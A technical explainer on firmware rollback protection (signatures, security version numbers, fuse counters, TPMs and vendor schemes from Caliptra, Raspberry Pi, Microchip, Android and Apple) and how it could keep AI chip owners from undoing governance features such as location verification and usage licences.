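# Firmware Rollback Protection and the Enforcement of AI Chip Governance Features

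## Why older signed firmware can undo a chip rule

Firmware rollback protection stops a device from running an outdated version of its firmware, the low-level code that a chip loads at start-up and that controls its hardware. Makers of phones, games consoles, PCs and servers use it mainly to keep old security holes closed. It also matters for policy on AI chips, the processors (often called accelerators) that train and run AI models in data centres. Several proposals would use a firmware update to make these chips report their location or stop working without a current licence. An owner who can reinstall the old firmware can remove the new function.

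Much of the interest in such rules comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the main governance features. With location verification, a chip answers signed challenges from servers in known places, and the delay of each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. A usage licence is a signed digital permit for a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or halts until its owner obtains another. Metering counts the work a chip has done, for instance in clock cycles or arithmetic operations, to report it to a regulator or deduct it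 from a licence's allowance.

These features are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates location checks based on signal delay as near-term engineering and on-chip metering as still needing research. Licensing falls in between, because commercial chips already have some of the necessary parts but lack protection against a government that physically possesses them.

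Firmware appeals to people who want results soon. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding new circuitry to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, thought that a firmware-only licensing scheme could reach new and already-sold chips within about a year in the best case, assuming the chips already had rollback protection.

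### Signatures and secure boot

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) explains that firmware is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. On many devices, nobody ever updates it. An accelerator usually contains several components with their own firmware. Anyone who can replace that firmware can change what the hardware does, so chip designers sign it.

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signing authority, normally the chip designer, keeps one key private and publishes the other. To sign a firmware image, it computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Changing a single bit of the image makes the check fail, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that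 passes.

Secure boot applies this check every time the chip starts. A small piece of permanent code verifies the firmware's signature against a trusted public key and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. An owner can write a modified image into the chip's memory, but the chip will not run it.

The check establishes only that the key holder approved this exact image at some point, not that the image is the newest one or that the key holder would still approve it today. A signature made three years ago still passes, and the designer cannot recall the copies that customers have saved. RFC Editor's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, a reference document on updating small connected devices, lists this threat first. An attacker sends the device an "old, but valid" image and then exploits a known vulnerability in it.

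Attackers have rolled back firmware in practice. MITRE's *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to devices, records that the hacking group BlackTech downgraded firmware on Cisco equipment and used the older vulnerabilities to insert its own code. It also describes researchers who loaded outdated firmware onto a cash machine and made it pay out money. Both attacks relied on bugs in the old firmware. For a chip owner trying to escape a governance rule, even bug-free older firmware is worth reinstalling because it lacks the unwanted feature.

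### The worked case and the rule that blocks it

Suppose a chip ships with firmware release 1, which has no location verification, and the designer later adds that feature in release 2. Both releases carry valid signatures from the same key. The owner installs release 2, shows an inspector that it works, and then writes a saved copy of release 1 back into the chip's memory. At the next start-up, secure boot checks release 1 and runs it because its signature is still valid. The owner has removed location verification without breaking any cryptography.

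The remedy is a second test. Every firmware image carries a security version number (SVN), and the chip stores a floor, the lowest SVN it will accept. The chip runs an image only if both conditions hold:

**the signature verifies, and SVN ≥ floor.**

The SVN must be in the signed part of the image, or the owner could edit it. The floor must also rise. The table shows what happens to release 1 in three versions of the example.

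| What the designer does | SVN of release 1 | SVN of release 2 | Floor on the chip | Does release 1 still start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the feature but leaves the SVN alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Raises the SVN but not the floor | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Raises both | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |

The middle row is the easiest to get wrong, because the owner can still go back to older firmware even though release 2 looks properly numbered and the chip's version check works.

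A chip must accept an image whose SVN equals the floor, or a chip with a floor of 2 could not restart release 2. Likewise, RFC Editor's document says devices must reject numbers smaller than the stored one. Petrie and Aarne write that the number must be greater than a stored value, which is equivalent if the chip stores the highest forbidden number rather than the lowest permitted one.

The SVN is separate from the ordinary release number so the designer can choose which old versions to block. If release 3 only improves fan control, it can keep SVN 2, and an owner who finds it unstable can return to release 2 without losing location verification.

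Both tests work only if the owner can't control the signing key or the SVN floor. An attacker with a stolen signing key could make firmware with no location check and any SVN. An owner who can rewrite the floor could get around the version test. MITRE's *Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions* explains that lowering the stored number lets old firmware back in, while raising it can block future upgrades. MITRE advises keeping the number in unchangeable hardware such as fuses, with tight control over who can write to them.

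Designers can implement the rule with three tools. An anti-rollback counter stores the minimum allowed version as a value that can only rise. A minimum-version policy determines who may raise that minimum and when. A signed revocation list names particular images, versions or keys that a device must refuse, which is useful when a single bad release is above the minimum.

### How an outsider can check

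A regulator cannot see a chip's firmware version floor from outside, and has little reason to trust the owner's word if the owner is the suspect. Attestation is meant to provide evidence from the chip itself. The chip holds its own private key, and the manufacturer records the matching public key. On request, the chip measures the firmware it is running, signs the result and sends it to the verifier, who checks the signature against the manufacturer's record. The request should include a fresh random number for the chip to sign too. Otherwise the owner could save a good report and replay it later.

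Petrie wants the chip to report its floor as well as its firmware version. As the table above shows, a chip that truthfully reports release 2 can be back on release 1 an hour later if its floor is still 1.

The scheme also requires a private key that the owner cannot read. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who extracted the key could load it onto another chip and have that chip answer from an approved location. Attestation also only detects a downgrade and does not prevent it. If the owner disconnects the chip, no report arrives, and someone has to decide whether the network failed or the server was smuggled.

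### When the attacker is the owner

Firmware security normally protects a device's owner from other people. RFC Editor's document excludes physical attacks from its scope and treats any change to a device's behaviour without the owner's approval as a threat. By that standard, a location check that a government imposes on an unwilling owner is a threat. Chip governance reverses these roles, and O'Gara and colleagues state that the users themselves may be the attackers.

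According to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, chip firms do not typically design such security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

An owner with physical possession of the chip can attack the check directly. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method, the voltage glitch, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment when secure boot is checking a signature. A chip without defences against this may accept an image it should reject. The comparison between SVN and floor is also a brief operation inside the chip, so it needs the same protection.

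The owner also has more time than an intruder in somebody else's network, who risks discovery every day. The owner can work undisturbed for as long as the chip is worth using, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years.

Someone with thousands of identical chips can ruin a few dozen while looking for a weakness, and a purely software method, once found, will work on all the rest. A method that needs delicate work on each board is much less useful to anyone who wants a whole cluster. Petrie therefore gives priority to attacks that are easy to repeat across thousands of chips. Reinstalling old firmware is about as easy as an attack can be, since it needs no laboratory. It also leaves no marks on the hardware, so it would suit even a company that would never risk being caught opening up its chips. There is therefore a good case for rollback protection even on chips that a determined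 laboratory could break.

Finally, the owner can refuse updates. Unlike the victim of an ordinary hack, who wants the patch, an owner who dislikes the rule has a reason not to install it.

### Going back, holding out and breaking in

An owner who wants to escape a firmware rule can go back to the old version, never install the new one, or exploit a flaw in the current one. Rollback protection directly addresses only the first of these. Once the minimum version stored on the chip has been raised, the old version no longer starts, unless an attacker defeats the version check or tampers with the stored minimum.

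Rollback protection does nothing about an owner who never installs release 2. A chip with release 1 and a floor of 1 keeps passing its own test indefinitely, because the test uses the number stored on the chip, not the designer's latest release. A chip that has been offline for years may also accept an image that is newer than its current firmware but long out of date. RFC Editor's document treats this related weakness as a separate threat. If the user is the attacker, the document suggests confirmation from a trusted online server.

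For new chips, Petrie proposes loading the new firmware and raising the minimum accepted version in the factory. CNAS proposed a security module that would block any chip without valid, up-to-date firmware, and its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) lists forcing updates as one purpose of expiring usage licences. Both ideas require the chip to have the blocking or expiry mechanism already. A chip sold without one will keep running its original firmware, and the pressure to update it has to come from law, warranty terms or access to future purchases.

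Exploiting a flaw in current firmware is a different attack. Suppose release 2 has a bug that lets the owner switch off location verification. Its signature is valid and its SVN meets the floor, so the acceptance rule correctly lets it run. Petrie notes that this exposes more than the chips already running release 2. The owner of any chip with a floor low enough to accept the release can install it later to exploit the bug, and can keep doing so indefinitely.

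The designer can respond with release 3, which fixes the bug and carries SVN 3. On every chip that installs it and raises its floor to 3, release 2 will no longer start. But an owner who is already exploiting the bug will not want to install release 3, and rollback protection cannot force the update.

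## Version counters and where they are stored

The version test works only if the owner cannot lower the floor. Many chips keep the floor in fuses, which hold their state without power and change in only one direction. A conventional fuse is a thin conductor that breaks under a strong current. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage makes it conduct. In the designs described here, a blank bit reads as 0 and a burned bit as 1. According to Open Secura's *OTP Controller Technical Specification*, burning a bit cannot be reversed, unlike a write to flash memory.

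Burning a fuse takes a carefully timed electrical pulse. All About Circuits warns that a pulse that is too long can overheat the fuse block and damage adjacent circuitry.

### A boot with a fuse counter

Let *c* be the floor in the fuses and *v* the SVN of the image that is waiting to start. A boot then goes as follows:

1. The chip's permanent start-up code reads the fuses and decodes *c*.
2. It checks the image's signature and stops if the signature is invalid.
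3. It reads *v* from the signed part of the image.
4. If *v* is less than *c*, it refuses the image.
5. Otherwise it accepts the image. If the policy calls for a raise, it burns enough fuses to set *c* to max(*c*, *v*).

In the worked example, *c* starts at 1. When the chip first boots release 2, *v* is 2, so the chip burns one more fuse and from then on will not boot release 1.

The signature check has to come before any step that relies on *v*. Otherwise a forged image with a huge SVN could make the chip burn all its fuses, after which no genuine firmware would start.

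Caliptra, an open-source security block that designers can build into data-centre processors, uses this order. Its contributors include AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. Under its main specification, published by the industry consortium CHIPS Alliance (2025), the start-up code first checks that the signing keys match a fingerprint in the fuses and that nobody has revoked them. It then verifies the signatures, followed by the hashes of the firmware. It compares the SVN with the fuses only after these checks.

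Some chips also compare versions when an update arrives, so they don't install firmware that will not start. That check is not enough by itself, because an owner can skip the update process and write directly to the memory chip that holds the firmware.

### Why every raise uses up a fuse

The usual way to store a floor in fuses is to count the burned ones. Engineers call this thermometer encoding because the burned bits rise like the liquid in a thermometer: 000 is 0, 001 is 1, 011 is 2 and 111 is 3. Binary encoding is more compact. Each bit is worth twice as much as the one to its right, so three bits can represent any number from 0 to 7. But counting up in binary means turning some bits back to 0, as when 01 (1) becomes 10 (2), and a burned fuse can't be reset.

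| Floor | Binary | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 (impossible to reach from 01) | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | needs a third fuse |

To go from 1 (01 in binary) to 2 (10), the chip would have to burn the left bit and restore the right one. It can't restore a burned bit, so the counter ends up at 11, or 3. If the newest firmware has SVN 2, the chip will now refuse every existing release. Caliptra's general command for writing fuses guards against this kind of error by failing if the new data has a 0 where the chip already holds a 1, according to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*.

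Under any encoding, *n* bits allow at most *n* raises, because a raise has to change the stored pattern and the only way to change it is to burn at least one more bit. Thermometer encoding reaches that maximum while raising the floor by one each time. Binary can reach it too, but only if the designer numbers the successive floors 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so that each raise burns one more bit without clearing any.

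The limit does not apply to a field that the factory writes only once. Starting from blank, *n* fuses can take any of 2^*n* patterns, so 48 fuses could store any number up to about 281 trillion, although they couldn't count up through those numbers. Caliptra uses 384 fuses in this way to store the fingerprint of the vendor's public keys.

A design from the chipmaker Microchip avoids the awkwardness of binary by writing each new version number in a new place. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback* describes a chip where the device maker adds a record to one-time memory for each raise, and the start-up code uses the record with the highest version number. Going from 3 to 300 takes one record, the same as going from 3 to 4, whereas a thermometer counter would need 297 fuses. However, each record occupies more than 64 bits of memory, because the version number comes after eight bytes of other information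 in the layout given in Microchip's *Bootstrap Version Packet*. A thermometer counter needs only one bit to raise the version by one.

Microchip tells device makers to lock each record after writing it. Without the lock, someone with access to the memory might burn an extra bit in the tag that identifies the newest record. The start-up code might then fail to recognise that record and use an older one. If the code finds no record, it starts any firmware version, even with rollback protection switched on.

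### Faulty bits and interrupted burns

A fuse can burn incompletely or give a wrong reading years later. In a thermometer counter, each burned bit that reads as 0 lowers the floor by one, which may be enough to let a forbidden release start. In a binary counter, one bad bit could lower the floor from 8 to 0.

Designers therefore keep several copies of each bit. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends three fuses per step for the counters it adds to Caliptra, and a step counts as burned if any of its three fuses reads 1. An example in CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* stores the value 1 as 000111 and the value 2 as 111111. If one fuse in the second group fails and the chip reads 101111, it still decodes the value as 2.

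The RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, also stores three copies but takes a majority vote, according to RS-Key's *OTP fuses (RP2350)*. RS-Key is an open-source project that turns RP2350 boards into security keys for logging in to websites and computers.

If two of the three copies of a burned fuse read 0, a majority vote loses the step and the floor drops, but the any-of-three rule keeps both. If one blank fuse wrongly reads 1, the any-of-three rule raises the floor, possibly above the newest firmware's version, while a majority vote ignores the error. CHIPS Alliance prefers any-of-three because fuses are far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to change to 1 by themselves. Any-of-three also seems better when the owner is the attacker, since hiding a burned step would require making all three copies read 0.

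Ordinary error-correcting codes do not suit a fuse counter because their check bits depend on the data. When the data changes, some check bits would have to go from 1 back to 0, which a burned fuse cannot do. CHIPS Alliance expects such checks to fail after the chip has burned two bits of a counter.

Someone could also burn the right number of fuses in the wrong places. For example, the pattern 101 has two burned bits with a gap between them. Caliptra's decoder counts the burned bits, so it would return 2. A decoder that used the position of the highest burned bit would return 3, and one that stopped at the first gap would return 1. Microchip's documentation for a different chip, which has a 255-bit thermometer counter, includes a decoding example that covers both correct and misprogrammed values.

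A floor that is burned correctly but set to the wrong value is harder to deal with. If a release raises the floor to 9 when the designer meant 3, nobody can undo it. The designer has to issue new firmware with an SVN of at least 9, and the chip has wasted six counter steps.

Power can fail during a burn. With thermometer encoding and the any-of-three rule, a partial burn cannot lower the floor. Caliptra's start-up code retries the burn at the next boot. On the RP2350, an interrupted step counts only if at least two of its three copies have burned.

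If a chip starts release 2 before burning the version fuse, an unwilling owner could run release 2 for an inspector, deliberately cut the power before the burn, and go back to release 1. Caliptra avoids this by burning version fuses only from permanent start-up code, before any replaceable firmware runs. For some of its counters, the specification also calls for the code to read the fuse afterwards to verify the burn. A chip would need to stop if that check failed, because otherwise an owner who could block the burn would get the new firmware while keeping the old minimum version.

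An attacker can also interfere with how the chip reads its fuses. Caliptra's threat model lists an attacker who uses glitches to corrupt the version information read from the fuses. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 product brief* shows that the RP2350's fuse memory gets its power through an external pin. A public hacking challenge uncovered a security flaw in how that memory behaved when it lost power during a read. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354 and a new hacking challenge* reports that the company fixed the flaw in a later version of the chip by changing the circuitry around the fuse block. If a fault like this made burned fuses read as 0, the chip would calculate too low a floor even though the fuses were intact.

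### Microchip, the RP2350 and Caliptra

Microchip's counter is the largest of the three, with 255 bits so that it can represent the same 256 values (0 to 255) as an eight-bit number. The chip compares the decoded value with the firmware's major revision number. Firmware can read the decoded value but cannot overwrite it. Firmware can raise the floor by burning more fuses, but this happens only if the running firmware contains the instruction to do so. If the designer forgets that instruction, the result is the case in the middle row of the earlier table, where release 2 has a higher SVN but the floor stays at 1.

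RS-Key's *Anti-rollback* describes the RP2350's version counter as a 48-bit thermometer. When an image with a version above the floor boots, the chip's permanent start-up code immediately burns the counter up to that version. The owner of the board therefore raises the floor by signing an image with a higher version number and booting it.

The RP2350 also has a separate fuse that makes version numbers compulsory. Until this fuse is burned, an image with no version number starts regardless of the floor. That would matter for a governance update, because a designer may have started numbering its firmware only after release 1. RS-Key tells users to burn the fuse with a command. According to Embassy's *Struct rp_pac::otp_data_raw::regs::BootFlags0*, a register description in a programming library for the chip, the fuse burns automatically the first time an image with a version number boots.

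Caliptra's switch works in the opposite direction from the RP2350's. Version checking is on by default, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for its start-up code, lists a one-bit fuse that turns it off. The fuse exists partly for companies that handle rollback protection elsewhere on the circuit board. CHIPS Alliance says never to burn it on production devices and recommends that the start-up code enforce this. Because fuses are permanent, someone who could burn Caliptra's could turn protection off for good, however high the counter stood, while burning the RP2350's could only turn protection on.

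An outside verifier could at least detect this. Caliptra includes the state of the disabling fuse in its attestation measurements, along with the firmware's SVN and the floor. If checking is off, it records a floor of 0. This comes close to Petrie's proposal that chips report their floor as well as their firmware version.

Caliptra Core, the security block, compares the SVN with the floor and accepts or rejects the firmware. A companion processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), burns the fuses, because all fuse writes in this part of the chip go through it. For the main firmware, the MCU burns whatever floor Caliptra Core requests.

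A chip designer can also give individual components their own floors. A signed list gives each component's current SVN and the minimum SVN that the MCU should burn into fuses. The minimum can't exceed the current SVN, or the component's current firmware would be rejected. These floors are optional. If the list is missing, or a component has no assigned fuses, only the floor for the whole firmware package applies. A designer who put location verification in one component would need to ensure that one of these floors covered it.

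The rollback specification assumes an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for instance through its flash memory or a network boot server. An owner trying to reinstall release 1 is such an attacker. The wider Caliptra threat model also includes attacks such as glitching but excludes any that involve opening the chip's package. Some of Caliptra's other assumptions suit chip governance less well. Caliptra assumes that the owner signs firmware alongside the vendor, because it treats rollback protection as a service to owners. It also leaves updates to other parts of the system, since someone with physical access can "trivially nullify" them wherever they are handled. The owner can't lower the floor by selling the chip, though, because the new owner inherits the same floor.

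NXP, another chipmaker, stores two minimum version numbers on its i.MX95 processor, one for its own firmware and one for the device maker's. According to NXP's *i.MX95 Anti-rollback Protection Example*, neither minimum rises until someone sends the chip a separate command. The chip always enforces NXP's minimum, but it enforces the device maker's only after the maker has moved the chip out of its open development state. Until then, the device maker's outdated firmware still starts and the chip only logs an event. An inspector who finds a high number in the fuses would therefore still need to know whether the chip enforces it.

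### How long the fuses last

A counter's life in years is its number of steps divided by the number of times it is raised each year. The Caliptra specification requires each main counter to support at least 64 steps. The smallest counter in the table has eight steps and comes from an example configuration for Caliptra's component floors.

| Steps available | One raise a year | Four a year | Twelve a year |
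|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Caliptra component example) | 8 years | 2 years | 8 months |
| 48 (RP2350) | 48 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| 64 (Caliptra minimum) | 64 years | 16 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 255 (Microchip) | 255 years | about 64 years | about 21 years |

A counter with 48 steps would last four years if it were raised every month, which is longer than the three years or so that an AI accelerator stays in use. A component counter with eight steps would run out in two years even if it were raised only four times a year.

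Redundant copies reduce the number of steps that fit in a given space. Caliptra's reference layout sets aside 128 bits for the main firmware's counter. With three copies of each step, only 42 steps would fit, fewer than the required 64, so the extra copies need additional fuses beyond those 128 bits. The component counters have 32 bits each, enough for ten steps with three copies of each.

The table assumes that each raise adds one step. A designer can waste steps by skipping numbers or save them by delaying raises. RS-Key points out that if all the old images have SVNs no higher than the current floor, a single step shuts them all out. Three security fixes could then share one raise, although the earlier vulnerabilities would remain exploitable through rollback until then.

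A chip with a full counter still works and accepts updates. On an RP2350 with all 48 bits burned, every later image has to carry version 48. The chip rejects lower versions, but its owner can switch freely among the images numbered 48. If one of those images has a bug that disables location verification, the counter cannot block it. RS-Key's fallback is to sign new firmware with a new key and revoke the old one, which the RP2350's four key slots allow about three times.

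### Counters outside fuses

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor found in most recent PCs and many servers. It stores counters in its own rewritable memory, but it has no command that lowers them. In TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard, counters are 64 bits wide, so they won't run out in practice. The owner can delete a counter and create a new one, but the new counter continues from the highest value any earlier counter on that TPM had reached.

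A TPM is often a separate part on the circuit board, and the owner controls the wires to it. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate security chip by inserting a device into its connection. That device could answer a request for the floor with an old value. To prevent this, the main processor has to send a fresh random number with each request and check that the reply comes from its own TPM. The processor also has to refuse to start if the TPM is missing, because otherwise the owner could get rid of the floor by removing the TPM.

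Many storage chips for phones and embedded devices include a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small partition with similar safeguards. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, which the manufacturer can program into the storage chip only once. The storage chip also counts successful writes. To change the floor, the processor sends the new value, the current write count, and a code calculated from both with the key. The storage chip accepts the message only if the code and the count are correct, then adds one to the count. If the owner records that message and resends it later, the count no longer matches. When the processor reads the floor back, it sends a random number that the reply must include, so an old reply won't work either.

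This protection depends on the secret key. An owner who extracts the key can write a lower floor and calculate a valid code for it. The owner could also replace the storage chip with a blank one. If the processor then set up a new key and a floor of 0, the counter would be reset. A processor that has been paired with one storage chip must therefore reject any other, and it needs its own permanent memory to record the pairing.

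Flash memory inside the processor is harder for the owner to reach than flash on the board. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, uses internal flash. According to its *Mask ROM Specification*, the start-up code reads the boot policy, including any rollback settings, from a special page of flash and a small area of working memory. Unlike fuses, flash does not run out of steps, but it relies on access controls and software to keep the minimum firmware version from being lowered. A bug in code that can write to the page might therefore let an attacker lower it. Flash is also difficult to manufacture on the same silicon as the most advanced processors, so a leading AI accelerator is more likely to keep its firmware in a separate flash chip on the board.

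Some governance features need to count much faster than a version floor changes. O'Gara and colleagues discuss counters for a chip's total arithmetic operations, which would exhaust any number of fuses and wear out flash if the chip saved every increment. They suggest keeping the running total in working memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save if the power fails. For slower counts, the chip could do without the capacitor and round the total up at every start, so the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power. They would reserve fuses for rare events such as licence activations, which are as infrequent as raising a firmware floor.

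### Restoring an old copy

Ordinary flash on the circuit board has none of these protections, and an owner can read or rewrite it with inexpensive equipment. Suppose the accelerator in the worked case keeps its floor there. While the floor is still 1, the owner copies the contents of the flash chip to a laptop. The owner then installs release 2, which sets the floor to 2, and passes an inspection. Afterwards, the owner writes the saved copy back, which restores both release 1 and the floor of 1. At the next start, release 1 has a valid signature and is not below the floor, so it runs.

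Encrypting or signing the stored floor does not solve this, because neither shows that the value is the latest one. Suppose the chip uses a secret key to attach an authentication code to the floor, so that the owner cannot change the 2 to a 1. The owner can still restore the saved copy, which already contains a 1 with a genuine code that the same chip produced before the update.

Moving the check into the firmware would make the problem worse. RS-Key notes that such a check runs only after the start-up code has already launched the image being checked. In the worked example, release 1 might not contain the check at all.

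To detect an old copy, the chip needs a value stored outside the flash that the owner cannot roll back. It could keep a single counter in fuses and include that counter's value in the authentication code. Before the update, the record would contain "floor 1, counter 5". When the floor rises, the chip writes "floor 2, counter 6" and burns the sixth fuse. The owner can still restore the first record, but the chip rejects it because its counter value of 5 does not match the 6 in the fuses.

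This saves no fuses for a single floor, since the chip still burns one each time the floor is raised and might as well store the floor in fuses directly. It is more useful on an accelerator with separate floors for a dozen components, because one protected record can hold all twelve and the chip burns one fuse whenever any of them changes. The chip must also handle a power failure between writing the record and burning the fuse, or it could reject its own latest record. One solution is to write the new record, then burn the fuse, and keep the old record until the burn succeeds.

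## Who sets the minimum version and when it rises

A tamper-proof counter blocks only the firmware versions that someone has chosen to block. The signing authority largely makes that choice, because it writes the SVN into each release before signing it.

### Six releases and two raises

Suppose the designer in the worked case publishes six releases but raises the security version number (SVN) only twice, and each chip raises its minimum SVN to the highest it has run.

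| Release | What changed | SVN | Earlier releases that still start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original firmware | 1 | (there are none) |
| 2 | Adds location verification | 2 | None |
| 3 | Improves fan control | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Speeds up memory access | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Fixes a bug that let owners switch off location verification | 3 | None |
| 6 | Supports a new server model | 3 | 5 |

Six releases allow 15 downgrades, and raising the minimum version twice blocks 11 of them. The remaining four all keep location verification. Once a chip has run release 5, its owner can't return it to a release with the bug.

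If the designer had treated the fix in release 5 as routine and left the SVN at 2, the owner could have returned to release 4 at any time and used the bug again. The designer also has to choose the SVN before knowing everything about the release. Suppose someone discovers a year later that release 5 has a second vulnerability, which release 6 happened to fix. Both releases have SVN 3, and the designer can't change the SVN in a signed image. To block release 5, the designer has to sign the code of release 6 again, as release 7 with SVN 4.

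The minimum version restricts the chip's owner but not its designer. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* notes that a vendor can still return to an earlier version by repackaging it under a new number. In the worked case, the designer could sign the code of release 1 with SVN 4, and every chip would accept it. This is useful for undoing a bad update, but it also means that location verification lasts only as long as the designer keeps including it in the firmware. A government without its own signing key would have to use law or contract to require the designer to keep it.

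A release can also specify a minimum SVN below its own. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a component with SVN 10 and a minimum of 7, which leaves versions 7 to 9 usable. This lets a designer introduce an update in stages and make it permanent later. It can also mislead an inspector, because a chip can correctly report version 10 while its owner can still reinstall version 7.

### Raising the floor automatically or on command

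In one of the two methods MITRE describes, the minimum version rises automatically on reset. The permanent start-up code raises it once a newer image has passed its secure boot checks and loaded. According to MITRE, there is no period after that in which an attacker could reinstall the old version. But secure boot tests whether firmware is genuine, not whether it works well. If release 2 overheats the chip, the owner can't return to release 1 and has to wait for the designer to publish a newer release.

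If the minimum version rises only on command, the chip runs the new firmware but keeps the old minimum until an authorised management service sends a signed message. The service can delay that message until the release appears to have no serious faults. Until the message arrives, the chip will still start the old release.

The owner controls part of the timing under both methods. Under the automatic method, the owner decides when to install the update and restart the chip, but has no control after that. Under the commanded method, an owner who controls the network can also stop the message from reaching the chip. MITRE treats blocking as a way to disable a device, because in its account a device that never receives the message never accepts the firmware and doesn't begin operating. An unwilling owner would instead block the message to keep release 1 available.

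If the chip operates normally while it waits for the message, the owner can block the message and keep the old release usable for the life of the chip. If the chip refuses to operate until the message arrives, blocking gains the owner nothing, but a network failure could leave an honest customer with idle hardware. A designer could compromise by letting the chip run for a fixed number of hours before it needs the message.

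On some AMD servers, the operator decides when the minimum version rises. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a command called SNP_COMMIT, which the software managing a server's virtual machines can issue after a firmware update to prevent a return to previously committed firmware. This is sensible for a cloud company that wants to test an update before giving up the old version, but it leaves the decision to the operator that a governance rule is meant to restrain.

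However, SNP_COMMIT has a second effect that would be worth copying. It updates the firmware version shown in the server's attestation reports, so an operator whose customers insist on seeing the new version has a reason to give up the old one.

### Android's rollback index

Android phones use a third kind of timing, in which the floor rises after the new software is known to work. Android Verified Boot, the operating system's version of secure boot, calls the SVN a rollback index. A phone can store several floors, each for a different part of its software. According to Android's documentation, a locked phone starts an image only if each of the image's rollback indexes is at least as high as the corresponding stored floor.

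Many phones have two slots for system software, A and B. The phone installs an update in the idle slot and then restarts from it. If the new version fails, the phone can return to the old slot. If the phone automatically raised the stored index when the new version first started, it could no longer do so. Android therefore recommends raising the index only when the phone is running from a slot it has marked as successful. In one possible implementation, the phone starts the new system, marks the slot as successful, and raises the index at the next restart.

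An accelerator designer could borrow this approach, but would need to plan for an owner who doesn't want the update to succeed. The owner might cut the power before the chip records a success, which would keep the old release available. Limiting the number of trial starts would help.

For operating systems that let users switch freely between versions, Android recommends setting each stored index to the largest value that still allows every bootable slot to start. In the documentation's example, slot A has indexes of 42 and 101 and slot B has 43 and 103, so the stored indexes would be 42 and 101. Neither could rise until an update replaced the contents of slot A, the older slot, so this policy would be a poor choice for a governance feature.

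Android also lets a user who is physically present unlock the phone, which then treats a rollback error as non-fatal. Unlocking erases the user's data and resets every stored index to zero. Locking the phone again also resets the indexes, so an old, validly signed system could then start even on a locked phone.

This makes sense for Android's purpose, which includes protecting the data on a stolen phone. A thief can install an old version only after the phone has erased everything. An accelerator's owner can copy the data elsewhere first and lose nothing comparable, so a governance feature would be ineffective if the chip allowed this kind of unlocking.

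### Components without a floor

An accelerator board runs several pieces of firmware, and a minimum version for one does not protect the rest. Suppose the main controller has a minimum version of 2, but the component that measures network delay for the location check has none. If the chip verifies each component separately, the owner can reinstall an older version of the delay component, in which a bug allows false readings, while the controller stays on release 2 and correctly reports it.

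Caliptra reduces this risk by enforcing a minimum security version number (SVN) for the whole firmware package, but two packages with the same SVN may contain different versions of a component, and the owner can switch between them.

The optional component floors described earlier can close that gap, but only for components with fuses assigned to them. For any other component, the chip only logs a warning, so designers can add components without stopping the chip from starting. The warning does little against an owner who also controls the server. Several components can share a slot to save fuses, which suits parts that the designer always updates together.

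The list that holds the components' version numbers has its own SVN and minimum SVN, so the owner can't substitute an older list with lower minimums. But a designer who introduces the list in release 2 also has to raise the minimum SVN for the whole package, or the owner could install an earlier package that has no list.

On Android, the rollback index defaults to 0 if the company building the software never sets one. The device still checks the index at every start, but every validly signed version passes.

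### Apple's signed approvals

Apple keeps the minimum version on its own servers. To install system software, an iPhone or iPad needs both the software and Apple's current permission to use it. The same applies to a Mac on its Full Security setting. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes the procedure:

1. The installer sends Apple a hash of each part of the new software, the device's permanent identification number (ECID), and a nonce, which is a random number for one use.
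2. Apple's server compares the hashes with those of the versions that Apple currently permits.
3. If they match, the server adds the ECID to the approval, signs it and sends it back.
4. At start-up, the device checks that the signature is Apple's and that the approval matches both its own ECID and the software it is about to run.

Apple blocks an old version by no longer approving it. This uses no fuses and immediately affects new installations on every device, including those that have been unused for years. Apple could also reverse the decision by approving the version again, whereas a blown fuse cannot be restored.

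Apple's system also addresses the stale-update problem from the first section, as the independent developer saurik explains in *Where did my iOS 6 TSS data go?* (2013). Under an ordinary version check, an owner still on release 1 could install release 4 for its useful bug, even after release 6 came out. Under Apple's system, that owner can install only what Apple currently approves, though Apple still can't make anyone update.

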